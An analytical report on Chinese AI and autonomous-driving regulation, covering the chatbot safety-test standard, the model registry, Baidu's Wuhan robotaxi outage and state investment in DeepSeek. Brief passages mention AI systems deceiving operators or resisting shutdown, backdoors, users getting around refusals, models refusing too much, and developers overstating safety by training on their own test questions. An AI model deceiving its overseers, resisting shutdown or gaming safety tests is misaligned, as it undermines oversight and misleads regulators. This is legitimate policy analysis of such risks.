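The company writes a bank of test questions covering all 31 risks and tests the model on a sample of them. People check one set of answers, and software checks another. Two more question banks test when the model refuses to answer. The company must also check its training data and may not use any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".

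| Check | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 judged by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% safe in each |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |
| Training data, checked by people | n/a | 4,000 items for each medium | At least 96% acceptable |
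| Training data, checked by software | n/a | 10% of the data for each medium | At least 98% acceptable |

The limit on refusals stops a company from passing with a model that avoids every sensitive subject. A general-purpose model is expected to answer some questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so its developer has to train it to discuss these subjects in a way that officials will accept, which is harder than blocking them.

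The 90% pass mark applies to the whole sample, with no minimum for each type of risk. If a company draws the smallest permitted sample at random from the smallest permitted question bank, people judge 1,000 answers, of which up to 100 may be unsafe. If 50 questions in the bank are about promoting terrorism or extremism, the fewest the standard allows, about 25 of them will be in the sample. The model could answer all 25 unsafely, along with 75 questions on other subjects, and still pass.

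The refusal test might not catch this model either. Its bank needs only 20 questions on terrorism out of 500, so a sample of 300 would contain about 12. The model can answer up to 15 questions that it should refuse and still pass, so it could answer all 12. Such a lopsided model is unlikely, and an official who noticed 25 unsafe answers about terrorism would probably object whatever the total. Still, a pass mark for each type of risk would catch such a model with little extra work.

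The 10% limit applies to the model's output, which the standard defines as text that no filter has processed. Users of the finished service should see a lower rate of unsafe answers, because the standard also requires companies to screen what users type and because the test questions are deliberately provocative. If a chatbot answers 10 million questions a day and one in a thousand resembles those in the bank, a model at the pass mark would produce up to 1,000 unsafe answers a day before filtering. That may be tolerable if the answers insult people from another province, but much less so if they give practical help with an attack.

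A bigger weakness for the regulator is that the company writes its own test questions. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. This is sensible engineering, but a developer that trains on its test questions will get a score that overstates the model's safety. The company must update its bank at least once a month, which helps somewhat. Regulators and outside evaluators can also use the standard, and they can ask questions the company has never seen.

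Companies that take the test also helped to write it. The organisations that drafted the standard include five champions: Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, iFlytek and Qihoo. Champion status was evidently not required, because DeepSeek, MiniMax, 01.AI and several other developers without it also took part, as did universities and a research institute of the public security ministry.

### Champions and other firms in the registry

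The first eight models opened to the public on 31 August 2023, sixteen days after the Measures took effect. According to Pandaily's *China Approves the First Batch of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, they came from Baidu, ByteDance, Zhipu AI, Baichuan and the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing, and from SenseTime, MiniMax and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in Shanghai. Only Baidu and SenseTime were designated champions. Three more champions, Huawei, Tencent and iFlytek, were preparing to launch, according to TechNode's *11 Chinese tech companies granted permission to fully release ChatGPT-like tools* (2023). With these three, champions made up five of the first eleven.

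Five out of eleven is a large share for a group of fifteen firms when Chinese developers had already launched almost 80 large language models, the figure given in Yicai Global's *Baidu, SenseTime, ByteDance Among First Eight to Open Public Access to LLMs*. Even so, the individual cases suggest that the champion title did not speed up approval. Alibaba, also a champion, had applied but was not among the eight, although TechNode relayed another outlet's report in which somebody at Alibaba's cloud unit said that the filing was complete. The eight did include ByteDance, a company of comparable size without the title, and Baichuan, a startup only a few months old.

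Location seems to separate the first eight from the rest at least as well as the title does. All eight were based in Beijing or Shanghai. Of the champions that had to wait, Alibaba was in Hangzhou, Huawei and Tencent were in Shenzhen, and iFlytek was in Hefei. Every application starts at a provincial office, and some offices may have been quicker or better prepared. The government may also have wanted a mix of large companies, startups and state laboratories in the first group.

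Public records give the date of approval but not the date of application, so outsiders can't compare how long each firm waited, and can't rule out a modest advantage for champions. But the title was neither necessary nor sufficient for a firm to be in the first group.

Since then the registry has grown far beyond the champions. The Cyberspace Administration's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports 1,245 filed services by 31 October 2026, plus 955 apps that run on filed models. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The agency accepted 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, about 50 a month, up from 37 in 2025. The agency doesn't seem to be keeping many companies out, though the totals exclude applicants that failed or gave up.

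These official totals do not separate champions from other firms, but an older count allows a comparison. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* combined the generative AI filings with the deep synthesis registry and found 3,739 entries in April 2025. Its table of well-known developers includes eight champions and twelve other firms or groups. Alibaba and its affiliate Ant had 66 entries, Tencent 52, Baidu 24, SenseTime 19, iFlytek and Huawei 10 each, JD.com 9 and Hikvision 8. Among the other firms, NetEase had 37, the partly state-owned computer maker Inspur 28, ByteDance 20, Zhipu 14 and DeepSeek only 3.

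The eight champions average about 25 entries each and the other twelve about 12. Most of that gap comes from Alibaba and Tencent, which own many apps. Without those two, the champions' average falls to about 13. Trivium China also argues that a high count mostly reflects how many subsidiaries, apps and projects a company has. Size explains the pattern about as well as the champion title does, and the mechanism is clear, since larger companies have more products to file. The eight champions together held only about 5% of all entries, so most of the regulator's work concerned companies without that title.

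Size probably also helps with the test itself. A company needs trained annotators, staff to monitor the service, question banks updated monthly and a library of at least 10,000 keywords updated weekly. These costs are small for Tencent but substantial for a startup. Repeated filings should also make a large company's products more familiar to officials, an advantage that Carpenter's model predicts even if officials show no favouritism.

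Local governments partly cancel this advantage by paying companies to file. Qian found that Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million yuan in 2023 to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) in 2025, and that dozens of cities offer at least 500,000 yuan for each filing. The payments encourage companies to reveal their models to the state, which gives the regulator more information. They also encourage local officials to seek as many filings as possible, whatever the quality. Qian warns that some entries may reflect the payments more than real innovation. Any firm that complies can receive this kind of state favour, which is probably better for enforcement than a title that a firm keeps regardless of how it behaves.

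### What the test leaves out

The standard focuses on political content and discrimination, which account for 17 of the 31 risk types. It requires at least 850 questions on these 17 types and at least 280 on the other 14, and companies decide how to divide the rest of the question bank. It requires keywords only for the same 17 types.

None of the 31 types covers dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks without human help. None covers loss of control either, where an AI system deceives its operators or resists being shut down. Some dangerous answers would still count as failures. Instructions for a bomb, for example, might come under terrorism, illegal content or danger to somebody's health. But the test examines only the model's replies to questions. A model that refuses could still have the dangerous ability, and a user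 who found a way around the refusal could use it. To measure the ability, testers would have to switch off the model's refusals and give it tools and long tasks.

The standard does address some technical security risks. Companies must regularly inspect their models for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and watch for attempts to manipulate the models through their inputs. These duties are useful, but they deal more with tampering by outsiders than with what the model itself might do.

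The system also has gaps in timing and scope. Qian notes that the registry generally records a family of models only once, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 appear under a single entry. Under the standard, companies should reassess a model after an important update, but they do the assessment themselves. A champion could therefore file a modest chatbot and later offer a much more capable model under the same name without the change appearing in the registry. The system does not cover non-public research, internal use or services offered abroad. These omissions are serious for frontier AI, because a developer may use its best model internally for months before release.

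Voluntary promises cover part of the gap. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance, including the national champions Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, as well as DeepSeek, which is not a champion. They promised to set up safety teams, try to make their own models misbehave before release, and support research on the safety of advanced systems. Zhipu, which is not a champion either, had gone further in May 2024. At the AI summit in Seoul it joined fifteen foreign companies in promising to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those levels.

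China's government-backed *AI Safety Governance Framework*, revised in September 2025, discusses the risks of losing control of AI and of people misusing it to make weapons. But the framework is guidance, and a company could ignore it or the commitments of 2024 without breaking the law. If Alibaba skipped a test for dangerous capabilities, the Cyberspace Administration might not find out, and it would have no obvious rule to enforce if it did.

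### The law in late 2026 and the penalties behind it

China still has no national law dedicated to AI, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported on 4 November. The day before, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said at a press conference that the government intends to speed up a comprehensive law. The government had announced much the same in the summer, when legal scholars discussed the plan in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), so the latest promise is only weak evidence that a law is close. The official came from the commission's department for innovation and high technology. If that department has a large part in the drafting, people whose job is to promote the industry will again help decide how strictly the state regulates it.

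A draft law that legal scholars proposed in March 2024 comes closer to a duty on frontier models. It would single out "critical AI" for special attention and penalise companies that failed to comply, according to the summary in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024). The legislature has not enacted it. None of the binding rules described above imposes a safety duty on a model because of its training compute or dangerous capabilities.

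The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, brought AI into one of China's main national technology statutes for the first time. Its new AI article commits the state to support research, data and computing power, and to improve ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it sets no specific test for developers to pass. The amendment also raised the law's highest fine to 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million. A fine of that size could ruin a startup, but Alibaba's 2021 antitrust fine was more than 1,800 times as large.

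The Cyberspace Administration has kept adding duties for particular AI products. Measures on AI services that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026, and the agency accepted one filing for such a service in September and October. The harder question of what to do about highly capable general models remains open.

In the first phase of its 2026 campaign against the misuse of AI, the agency took action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal content, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). With a total that large, most of the products must have been small apps, so the figure is little evidence of how the agency treats a champion. Removing a thousand face-swapping apps would do the state no harm, whereas suspending Baidu's chatbot would affect millions of users and embarrass the ministries that had promoted the company.

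The best-known heavy penalties on Chinese technology companies were imposed under other laws. Alibaba and Meituan were fined for breaking antitrust law. In July 2022 the Cyberspace Administration itself fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) for violating data and cybersecurity laws. This shows that the agency will punish a very large company, but not that it would punish a favoured one, because Didi was not a designated champion. The fine could also be that large because China's personal information law allows fines of up to 5% of annual revenue. A champion could face a fine on that scale if its chatbot leaked users' medical records, but might not if the chatbot helped somebody build a weapon.

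Under the Interim Measures themselves, the most important sanction is suspension. The state could probably suspend any single developer's service without much disruption, because China has many developers. By September 2026, twelve Chinese organisations had trained a model with at least 500 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), compared with six in the United States, according to *China's AI Policies* by Jernite, Chen and colleagues. If the Cyberspace Administration suspended one company's chatbot, most users could switch to another within minutes. But all twelve had also released at least one model of that size for anyone to download, and suspending a service does not remove the copies people already have.

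## Baidu's robotaxi failure in Wuhan

In August 2022 Baidu, China's designated champion for autonomous driving, began selling rides in driverless cars in the central Chinese city of Wuhan. China had no national law written for such cars, and it still has none in force. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would hold the manufacturer responsible for any traffic violation that occurs while the automated system is driving, unless the manufacturer can prove that the system didn't cause it. The legislature gave the bill a first reading in August 2026, and it was still a draft in late November, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court told judges to decide compensation for crashes under the existing civil code and road law.

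Local permits, which Cheng and Lim cite as an example of lenient oversight, were therefore the main legal control on the service. They determine which roads the cars may use, whether the company may charge, and how many cars it may add, as Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) explains. A city can stop issuing these permits without a new law.

The service, Apollo Go, grew quickly. Consumption Daily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) describes Wuhan as Apollo Go's largest driverless zone in China, covering 3,000 square kilometres, where each car made up to 20 trips a day on average. Wang's *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (2026) reports that a 10-kilometre ride cost between 4 and 16 yuan (about $0.60 to $2.30), compared with 18 to 30 yuan in an ordinary taxi. In August 2025 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said the Wuhan cars had broken even, meaning a car's fares covered its direct running costs. Baidu does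 not publish its fleet size. The news site Parameter puts it at more than 1,000 driverless cars in Wuhan alone, while The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report, puts it at only hundreds of vehicles across more than a dozen cities.

Wuhan had some warning before the 2026 failure. In July 2024 several Apollo Go cars stopped in the street and caused a traffic jam, and in August a mapping fault led the company to pause the service. Residents were also protesting that the cars would put taxi drivers out of work. Regulators stopped approving new permits for several months from late 2024, according to Bloomberg to calm the public. The Bloomberg report does not mention any change to how the cars behaved when something went wrong.

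### The evening of 31 March 2026

Wuhan police received the first calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Apollo Go cars had stopped in the middle of main roads, including the second and third ring roads, and could not move. The Korean Electronic Times' *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (2026) puts the number of stopped cars at "dozens", and ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) puts it at 80 to 100. A traffic police officer said it was at least 100 in a video quoted in Firstpost's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by system failure*.

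The police said passengers got out safely and nobody was hurt, but ifeng and the Electronic Times report that other vehicles rear-ended stopped cars. The doors could be opened from inside, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. One was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours until traffic police came. Another told Wang about being close to tears on an elevated road and receiving only a half-price coupon afterwards.

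The emergency buttons worked for some passengers but not others. One man pressed his several times and was cut off each time, then needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service, according to ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Consumption Daily quotes another passenger, whose screen showed a message that help would arrive in five minutes. After ten minutes without help, he pressed the button. An agent answered within seconds, blamed a network fault, offered a refund and told him to get out. The support line was probably overloaded with calls, though a failed connection in some of the cars would look the same to a passenger.

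The police called the cause a "system failure" and have published nothing more precise. Press accounts mostly agree that the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud platform and then stopped where they were, following a "minimal risk strategy", a rule for what a car does when it can no longer drive normally. ifeng presents this explanation as established, but the analysts in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) offered it only as a possibility, alongside a flaw in the driving software. The agent's statement to the passenger fits the cloud explanation but is weak evidence, because support staff may not have known the cause.

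Stopping in place is a reasonable rule for one car with a broken sensor, but it becomes dangerous when many cars have the same reason to stop. Suppose that 1,000 cars each have a one in a thousand chance of stopping on a given evening, and that their faults are unrelated. On average one car will stop each evening, and ten or more will stop on the same evening about once in 25,000 years. If all the cars depend on one cloud link, a single failure of that link can stop a hundred of them, however reliable each car is. Testing cars one at a time would not reveal this risk unless the testers cut the connection.

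The cloud explanation also doesn't account for why, if Baidu had more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan, around nine in ten did not stop in traffic. Some would have been parked or charging, and others may have been connected through servers that kept working. An investigation could find out why these cars were not affected, which would matter to every company that runs a fleet this way.

### Halting the service and freezing permits

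Apollo Go's customer service confirmed on 1 April that the company had stopped taking orders throughout Wuhan. It is unclear whether Baidu stopped first and the city then kept the service closed, or whether officials ordered the halt that night. On 2 April an employee of the city's transport bureau told reporters that the authorities had begun an investigation, were pressing the company to fix its faults, and would publish the results of both.

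The central government became involved within weeks. Three agencies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, met officials from the cities that had robotaxis or were testing autonomous cars, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources. The agencies told the cities to review their programmes and monitor safety more closely. The same sources said in late April that China had suspended new licences for Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves under set conditions without needing a human to take over. Companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new tests or expand to another city. The ministries did not respond to Bloomberg's questions, but later reports that permits had resumed support the anonymous accounts of the freeze.

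The freeze applied to expansion, and two Chinese competitors, Pony AI and WeRide, said their existing operations were normal. Wang reports that Baidu's Apollo Go, by contrast, suspended service for repairs in several cities besides Wuhan. Passengers saw its test cars in Shenzhen and Dongguan from late May, and by late June the service was back in Shenzhen, Suzhou, Chongqing and Chengdu, but not in Nanjing, Hefei or Wuhan. The app still listed Wuhan as open but showed no available cars to any user.

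Authorities resumed issuing permits in some cities in July. One of the first went to another competitor, Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*. At the start of August, passengers could again order Apollo Go cars in three Wuhan districts away from the busiest parts of the city. Users in the economic development zone got rides, but some in Caidian district waited a long time without being matched to a car.

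Service had not recovered as fully as the August reports suggested. In November the city told residents who asked that Apollo Go was conducting road tests in the development zone to prepare for a phased return of its commercial pilot. Huxiu, which reported this reply, also said that some districts had gradually resumed service. Perhaps the August rides were part of a limited trial, or the company later withdrew some of them. Either way, Baidu had not fully restored its Wuhan service almost eight months after the failure.

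### The mandatory standard

China's first mandatory safety standard for automated driving systems (GB 44721-2026) directly addresses the kind of failure that occurred in Wuhan, but the failure did not prompt it. The industry ministry started work on it in 2025 and had published a draft by February 2026 (*China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems*, 2026). A final week of public comment followed in June. Regulators approved the standard on 30 July, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, the date the ministry had proposed before the outage.

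The June draft allowed companies to help their cars remotely, but the driving system could not depend on that help to drive. If the connection failed, the car had to reach safety using its own equipment. The draft also barred the system from switching itself off while the car was moving, except into a few safe modes such as a controlled stop. According to TechNode, the final text also covers remote assistance. Sun Hang, who helped draft it, said in Xinhua's *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线* (2026) that a Level 4 car in difficulty should move to a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic, and stop there. If all the Apollo Go cars had been able to do this on 31 March, a cloud failure would have left a hundred cars parked by the roadside. Elevated roads without a hard shoulder may remain a problem, since a car there has no safe area nearby.

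The standard also sets a general requirement that an automated system drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human. Inspectors will review the manufacturer's safety management and its file of evidence, and an outside laboratory will then test the system on a track, on public roads and in simulation, according to the industry ministry's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). This is stricter than the security assessment for chatbots, in which developers write their own test questions. The state can probably be stricter about cars because it has tested them for decades and people broadly agree on what a competent driver does.

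Baidu's cars returned to Wuhan's roads almost a year before the standard takes effect. Until then, officials can impose the same conditions through permits, and may have done so, but they have not published any. The ministry describes the standard as a baseline for admitting products to the market, which leaves some doubt about how soon it will apply to cars already in service.

Shanghai has moved faster. Its rules on testing and demonstrating autonomous vehicles, in force since 30 October 2026, require a company to send staff to a stalled driverless car within 15 minutes. They also require one remote safety officer for each car, unless officials approve one for every three. The 15-minute rule shortens passengers' waits in ordinary breakdowns, but the national standard is the better protection against a mass failure. A company with 20 recovery crews could comfortably meet the rule on a normal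 day, but most passengers would wait much longer if a hundred cars stopped together.

### How hard the state was on its champion

Baidu's driverless taxi service in Wuhan, its showcase for the technology, stayed closed for four months. The authorities kept the taxis off the road because they had failed, although the police had reported no injuries. The science ministry had chosen Baidu as a national champion in this same field. No other episode in China comes as close to a limit on a national champion's deployment for reasons of AI safety. The antitrust and tutoring cases of 2021 had shown that Beijing would hurt favoured firms, but over other matters.

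The national freeze is harder to interpret, because it held back Baidu's rivals for a fault in Baidu's cars. While Apollo Go was out of action, Pony AI and WeRide could not get permits for more cars to win over its passengers. The freeze may have been meant to protect Baidu's lead, but it may also have been a reasonable safety measure, since any fleet that depends on a cloud link could fail in a similar way and officials did not yet know which fleets were at risk.

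The details favour the safety explanation. Rivals kept their existing services while Baidu lost services in several cities, and Momenta received a new permit before Apollo Go returned to Wuhan. Investors apparently expected the freeze to hurt Baidu more, since its shares fell by as much as 3.9% in Hong Kong on the day of the Bloomberg report, while the two rivals' shares fell about 2%. Protecting Baidu does not seem to have been the main purpose, though concern for its position may have played some part.

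Hello, a smaller operator outside the champion scheme, offers a rough comparison. The company, best known for shared bicycles, began a robotaxi trial in Zhuzhou in August 2025. In November one of its cars hit something and did not stop immediately, and in December another trapped a pedestrian underneath it. The trial then stopped, and a city hotline could not say when it would resume. Cities therefore halted service after serious failures by both a champion and a firm that was not one. The cases differ too much to show which firm officials treated more strictly, because Hello's car ran over a person, while Baidu's failure was much larger but caused no reported injuries.

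The state could also stop Apollo Go without much disruption. Wuhan's residents lost cheap rides, and many wanted them back, but they still had ordinary taxis. Some drivers told Wang that traffic flowed better without the robotaxis, and the taxi drivers who had feared for their jobs had little reason to complain. Officials would find it much harder to withdraw a system that hospitals or government offices could not work without.

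Officials also learned of the failure without Baidu's help, because a hundred cars were blocking main roads and the public was calling the police. A language model that began giving dangerous advice would not cause such visible disruption. The Wuhan case is therefore good evidence that the state is willing to act once a failure is obvious, but it provides little evidence of whether officials would have found a hidden fault that only Baidu knew about.

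Baidu's wider expansion continued despite the halt. By the end of October, Apollo Go was operating or testing in 30 cities worldwide, and its cars had driven more than 390 million kilometres, up from about 330 million in May. Driverless orders in Shenzhen rose by about 170% between the second and third quarters, though part of that was probably recovery from the spring shutdown. Baidu did not mention Wuhan in the robotaxi news in its third-quarter report.

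The government remains keen on the technology. On 10 September nine central agencies, including the industry ministry, issued a plan for cars with automated driving to be in large-scale use by 2030. The ministry that wrote the safety standard is therefore also responsible for the industry's growth. Two weeks earlier, it had joined the police and two other agencies in a one-year inspection campaign that checks, among other things, whether manufacturers have tested automated driving functions adequately and kept the data an investigation would need. Strict rules may be compatible with rapid growth, since another failure like the one on 31 March would set the plan back. But if the standard proves too demanding for most companies to meet by July 2027, the ministry will have to choose between strict rules and rapid growth.

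### The missing findings

Wuhan's transport bureau promised in April to publish its findings. According to Consumption Daily, by early September Baidu had not disclosed the specific cause of the failure or what it had changed, and had not answered questions sent on 26 August. Neither the company nor the city appears to have published an explanation since. Huxiu's late-November account describes months of repairs but mentions no official finding or fine.

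Officials may know much more than they have released. They had months to question Baidu, and a mandatory standard on recording automated-driving data had been in force since January, although older cars may not have had to meet it. Officials may also have told other cities privately what to look for. But other companies need backup connections and a better rule for stopping if the fault lay in the cloud link, and they need to know whether their own driving software has the same flaw if it lay there instead. Passengers in the three reopened districts could not judge whether Baidu had fixed the fault that caused the failure.

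Baidu has a commercial reason to prefer that officials not publish the cause, since it is testing in London and expanding in Dubai, where regulators would be interested in an official Chinese finding. There is no evidence that this influenced Wuhan's decision. The investigation may be unfinished, or the city may not publish such findings for any company. Showing that Baidu's status explains the silence would require an example of Chinese officials publishing the cause of a similar failure at a company without that status.

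The draft traffic law would help investigators more than the public. It would let police obtain a car's data after a crash, require the manufacturer to cooperate, and let regulators order a company to stop using an automated system that endangered traffic. But the guide's summary of the bill's nine articles on automated driving mentions no duty to publish the results of an investigation. The crash provision might not apply to most of the Wuhan cars, which stopped without hitting anything.

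On 18 August, soon after the partial return, Apollo Go changed its terms of use to require passengers to accept that the technology is still being tested and that the network, the communications link or the power supply may fail. In November Li told an APEC meeting that the service was about ten times as safe as human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). If that figure counts crashes or injuries, it would hardly have changed after the evening when a hundred cars blocked the ring roads and nobody was hurt.

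## DeepSeek: state investment in a firm outside the original list

DeepSeek has never held a champion title from China's science ministry. It began in 2023 as the AI unit of High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund. For nearly three years its founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for research with High-Flyer's money and turned away outside investors. Two cheap and capable models, V3 and R1, made the company famous worldwide in early 2025.

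On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang attended a meeting with China's premier, Li Qiang. Four weeks later, President Xi Jinping invited him and other private entrepreneurs to a meeting in Beijing. The state invested in DeepSeek in June 2026. Political favour and state investment have made DeepSeek a national champion, though the government has not formally designated it as one.

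Officials embraced DeepSeek after its models had succeeded, so the government did not have to guess which firm would do well. But DeepSeek has no published duties in return, not even the annual report that designated firms must submit to the science ministry.

Most Chinese technology companies now take some state money, so taking it would not by itself make DeepSeek a champion. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the committed capital that one data provider tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021 (Chen 2026, *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*). Until June 2026, DeepSeek was unusual in having no outside investors.

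### Two funding rounds in 2026

DeepSeek changed its policy on outside funding to pay for computing capacity and better employee benefits, according to *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that founder Liang Wenfeng put about 20 billion yuan (roughly $3 billion) into the first round himself. Many people had expected the state's semiconductor fund to lead that round. The state's contribution came from a newer body, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, and was about a twentieth of Liang's.

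| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | About 51 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| National AI fund | About 1 billion yuan | 1 billion yuan |
| All state investors | 2% of the total | 27% of the total |
| Tencent | 10 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| Battery maker CATL, with affiliates or its chairman | 5 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| Valuation | About 351 billion yuan after the investment | About 500 billion yuan before the investment, as planned in August |

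All the June investors except the national AI fund accepted unusual terms. They put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, gave up their voting rights and agreed not to sell for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner. In return they got financial information and priority in later funding rounds. The national AI fund bought its shares directly, kept its voting rights and can sell at any time, according to *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊* (陈, 2026), which cites two unnamed people who spoke to the technology news site The Information.

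Company registration records partly support this account. They list the fund and the investors' partnership as separate shareholders, holding about 0.28% and 8.52% of DeepSeek respectively, as 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reported in July. The claims about voting rights and the freedom to sell come from the anonymous sources.

Two further documents make it possible to check the fund's stake. The robot maker Unitree sold shares to DeepSeek when it went public in August, so DeepSeek had to disclose its own ownership. It stated that Liang controls 99.7207% of the company, which leaves 0.2793% for everybody else, according to 金融界's *宇树科技IPO定价出炉，梁文锋旗下DeepSeek获战略配售* (2026). The same article puts the fund's payment at about 980 million yuan. The valuation comes from a luggage maker, Anhui Korrun, which told the stock exchange that a fund it had invested in paid 2.9 billion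 yuan for 0.8265% of DeepSeek. That price implies a company worth 350.88 billion yuan, so the national AI fund's money should have bought:

$$\frac{0.98}{350.88} \approx 0.0028 = 0.28\%$$

This matches both the registration records and DeepSeek's own statement. Jiang quotes a source who valued the company at about 400 billion yuan, but at that price the fund would have received a stake of only 0.25%. The lower valuation is probably right, although the luggage maker's filing does not specify whether the shares were new or carried special rights.

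### What a stake of 0.28% can do

The fund can't win a vote against Liang. Under Chinese company law, changing a company's charter takes two-thirds of the votes, and he controls nearly all of them. The other investors do not expect board seats, according to 金融界's *中国AI行业最大单轮融资* (2026), and it is unclear whether the fund got one. Nobody has reported that the fund holds the kind of veto that comes with a golden share.

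A small shareholder can still obtain information, because any shareholder in a Chinese limited liability company may read the board's resolutions and ask to inspect the accounting books. Those records might show that DeepSeek had cut its spending on safety staff, or that its directors had discussed a fault before a release, but not how a model behaves under testing. The right may shrink if DeepSeek lists in Shanghai, as it is preparing to do, because it would first have to become a joint-stock company, where only shareholders who together have held 3% of the shares for at least 180 days can ask for the accounting books.

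Threatening to sell its shares would give the government little leverage, because the fund supplied only about 2% of the money raised in June and other investors were eager to buy. A sale might alarm those investors by suggesting that the government had lost confidence in DeepSeek, but the government could signal that without owning shares.

The terms of the state's investment may be more revealing than its size. Liang imposed his conditions on Tencent, which invested ten times as much, but not on the state. He may have thought it unwise to refuse a government that can block his stock market listing. A more mundane explanation is that the fund's rules may forbid it to give up votes or lock up public money.

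In October the state's financial interest grew about thirtyfold. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that strong demand had nearly doubled the size of the round. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions had invested. They included the telecom operators China Mobile and China Telecom, the insurer China Life, and the investment banks CICC and CITIC Securities. Each put in 2 to 8 billion yuan, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026).

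State investors supplied about 19% of the money in the two rounds but own a much smaller share of the company. If the October investors paid the price planned in August, their 105.5 billion yuan bought 17.4% of DeepSeek, and the state's 27% share of that stake equals 4.7% of the company. Adding the fund's June shares brings the state's stake to just under 5%, of which the fund holds about 0.4%. These figures would be smaller if the price was higher. It is unclear whether the October investors have voting rights.

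These institutions also would not automatically act together. China Life presumably wants a return for its policyholders, while China Mobile may want DeepSeek's models for its own cloud services. The Communist Party could tell them all to press for a safety test, but it could give DeepSeek the same order directly. The Cyberspace Administration is not among the named investors, so anything the shareholders learn would have to pass to it from another part of the state. Information apparently failed to pass between parts of the state in the case of General Motors.

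### Zhang's case for platform state capitalism

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, thinks it "naive" to see the investment in DeepSeek as simple support for a national champion. She argued in a June 2026 essay in The Wire China that the Chinese government runs its technology sector much as a company runs a large digital platform. The government attracts firms with subsidies, regulates how they deal with one another, and makes it hard for them to leave. Zhang and S. Alex Yang of London Business School call this "platform state capitalism".

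Zhang compares the state's investments to those of large technology companies. Alibaba has reportedly bought shares in most of China's leading AI developers, including Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, and has paid for some of them partly in credits for its own cloud service. The startups get computing power, and Alibaba gets customers who would find it hard to switch. She thinks the national AI fund does something similar for China as a whole. The fund started in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) from the third phase of the state's semiconductor fund, and it invests in companies from chip designers to app makers. If DeepSeek's models run well on Chinese chips, the many developers who use the models have a reason to buy those chips. DeepSeek has worked with Huawei to adapt its V4 models to Huawei's Ascend chips, China's best alternative to Nvidia's.

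The investment can't have caused DeepSeek's work with Huawei, because DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, two months before the fund became a shareholder. At most, the investment rewarded or reinforced that work. DeepSeek also still wanted Nvidia's hardware. During the four months of the second round, the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, according to ifeng's summary of The Information's report, which was one reason DeepSeek doubled its target. Some of the state's money may therefore go towards the foreign chips that the fund is meant to replace.

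The October investors fit Zhang's argument better. They included the state-owned chip manufacturer SMIC and the memory maker CXMT, both of which gain if DeepSeek designs its models around Chinese hardware. Zhang is probably right that the state wants more from DeepSeek than the success of one company. But the state could pursue that aim through its control of permits, contracts and chip imports, and the 0.28% stake adds little to those powers.

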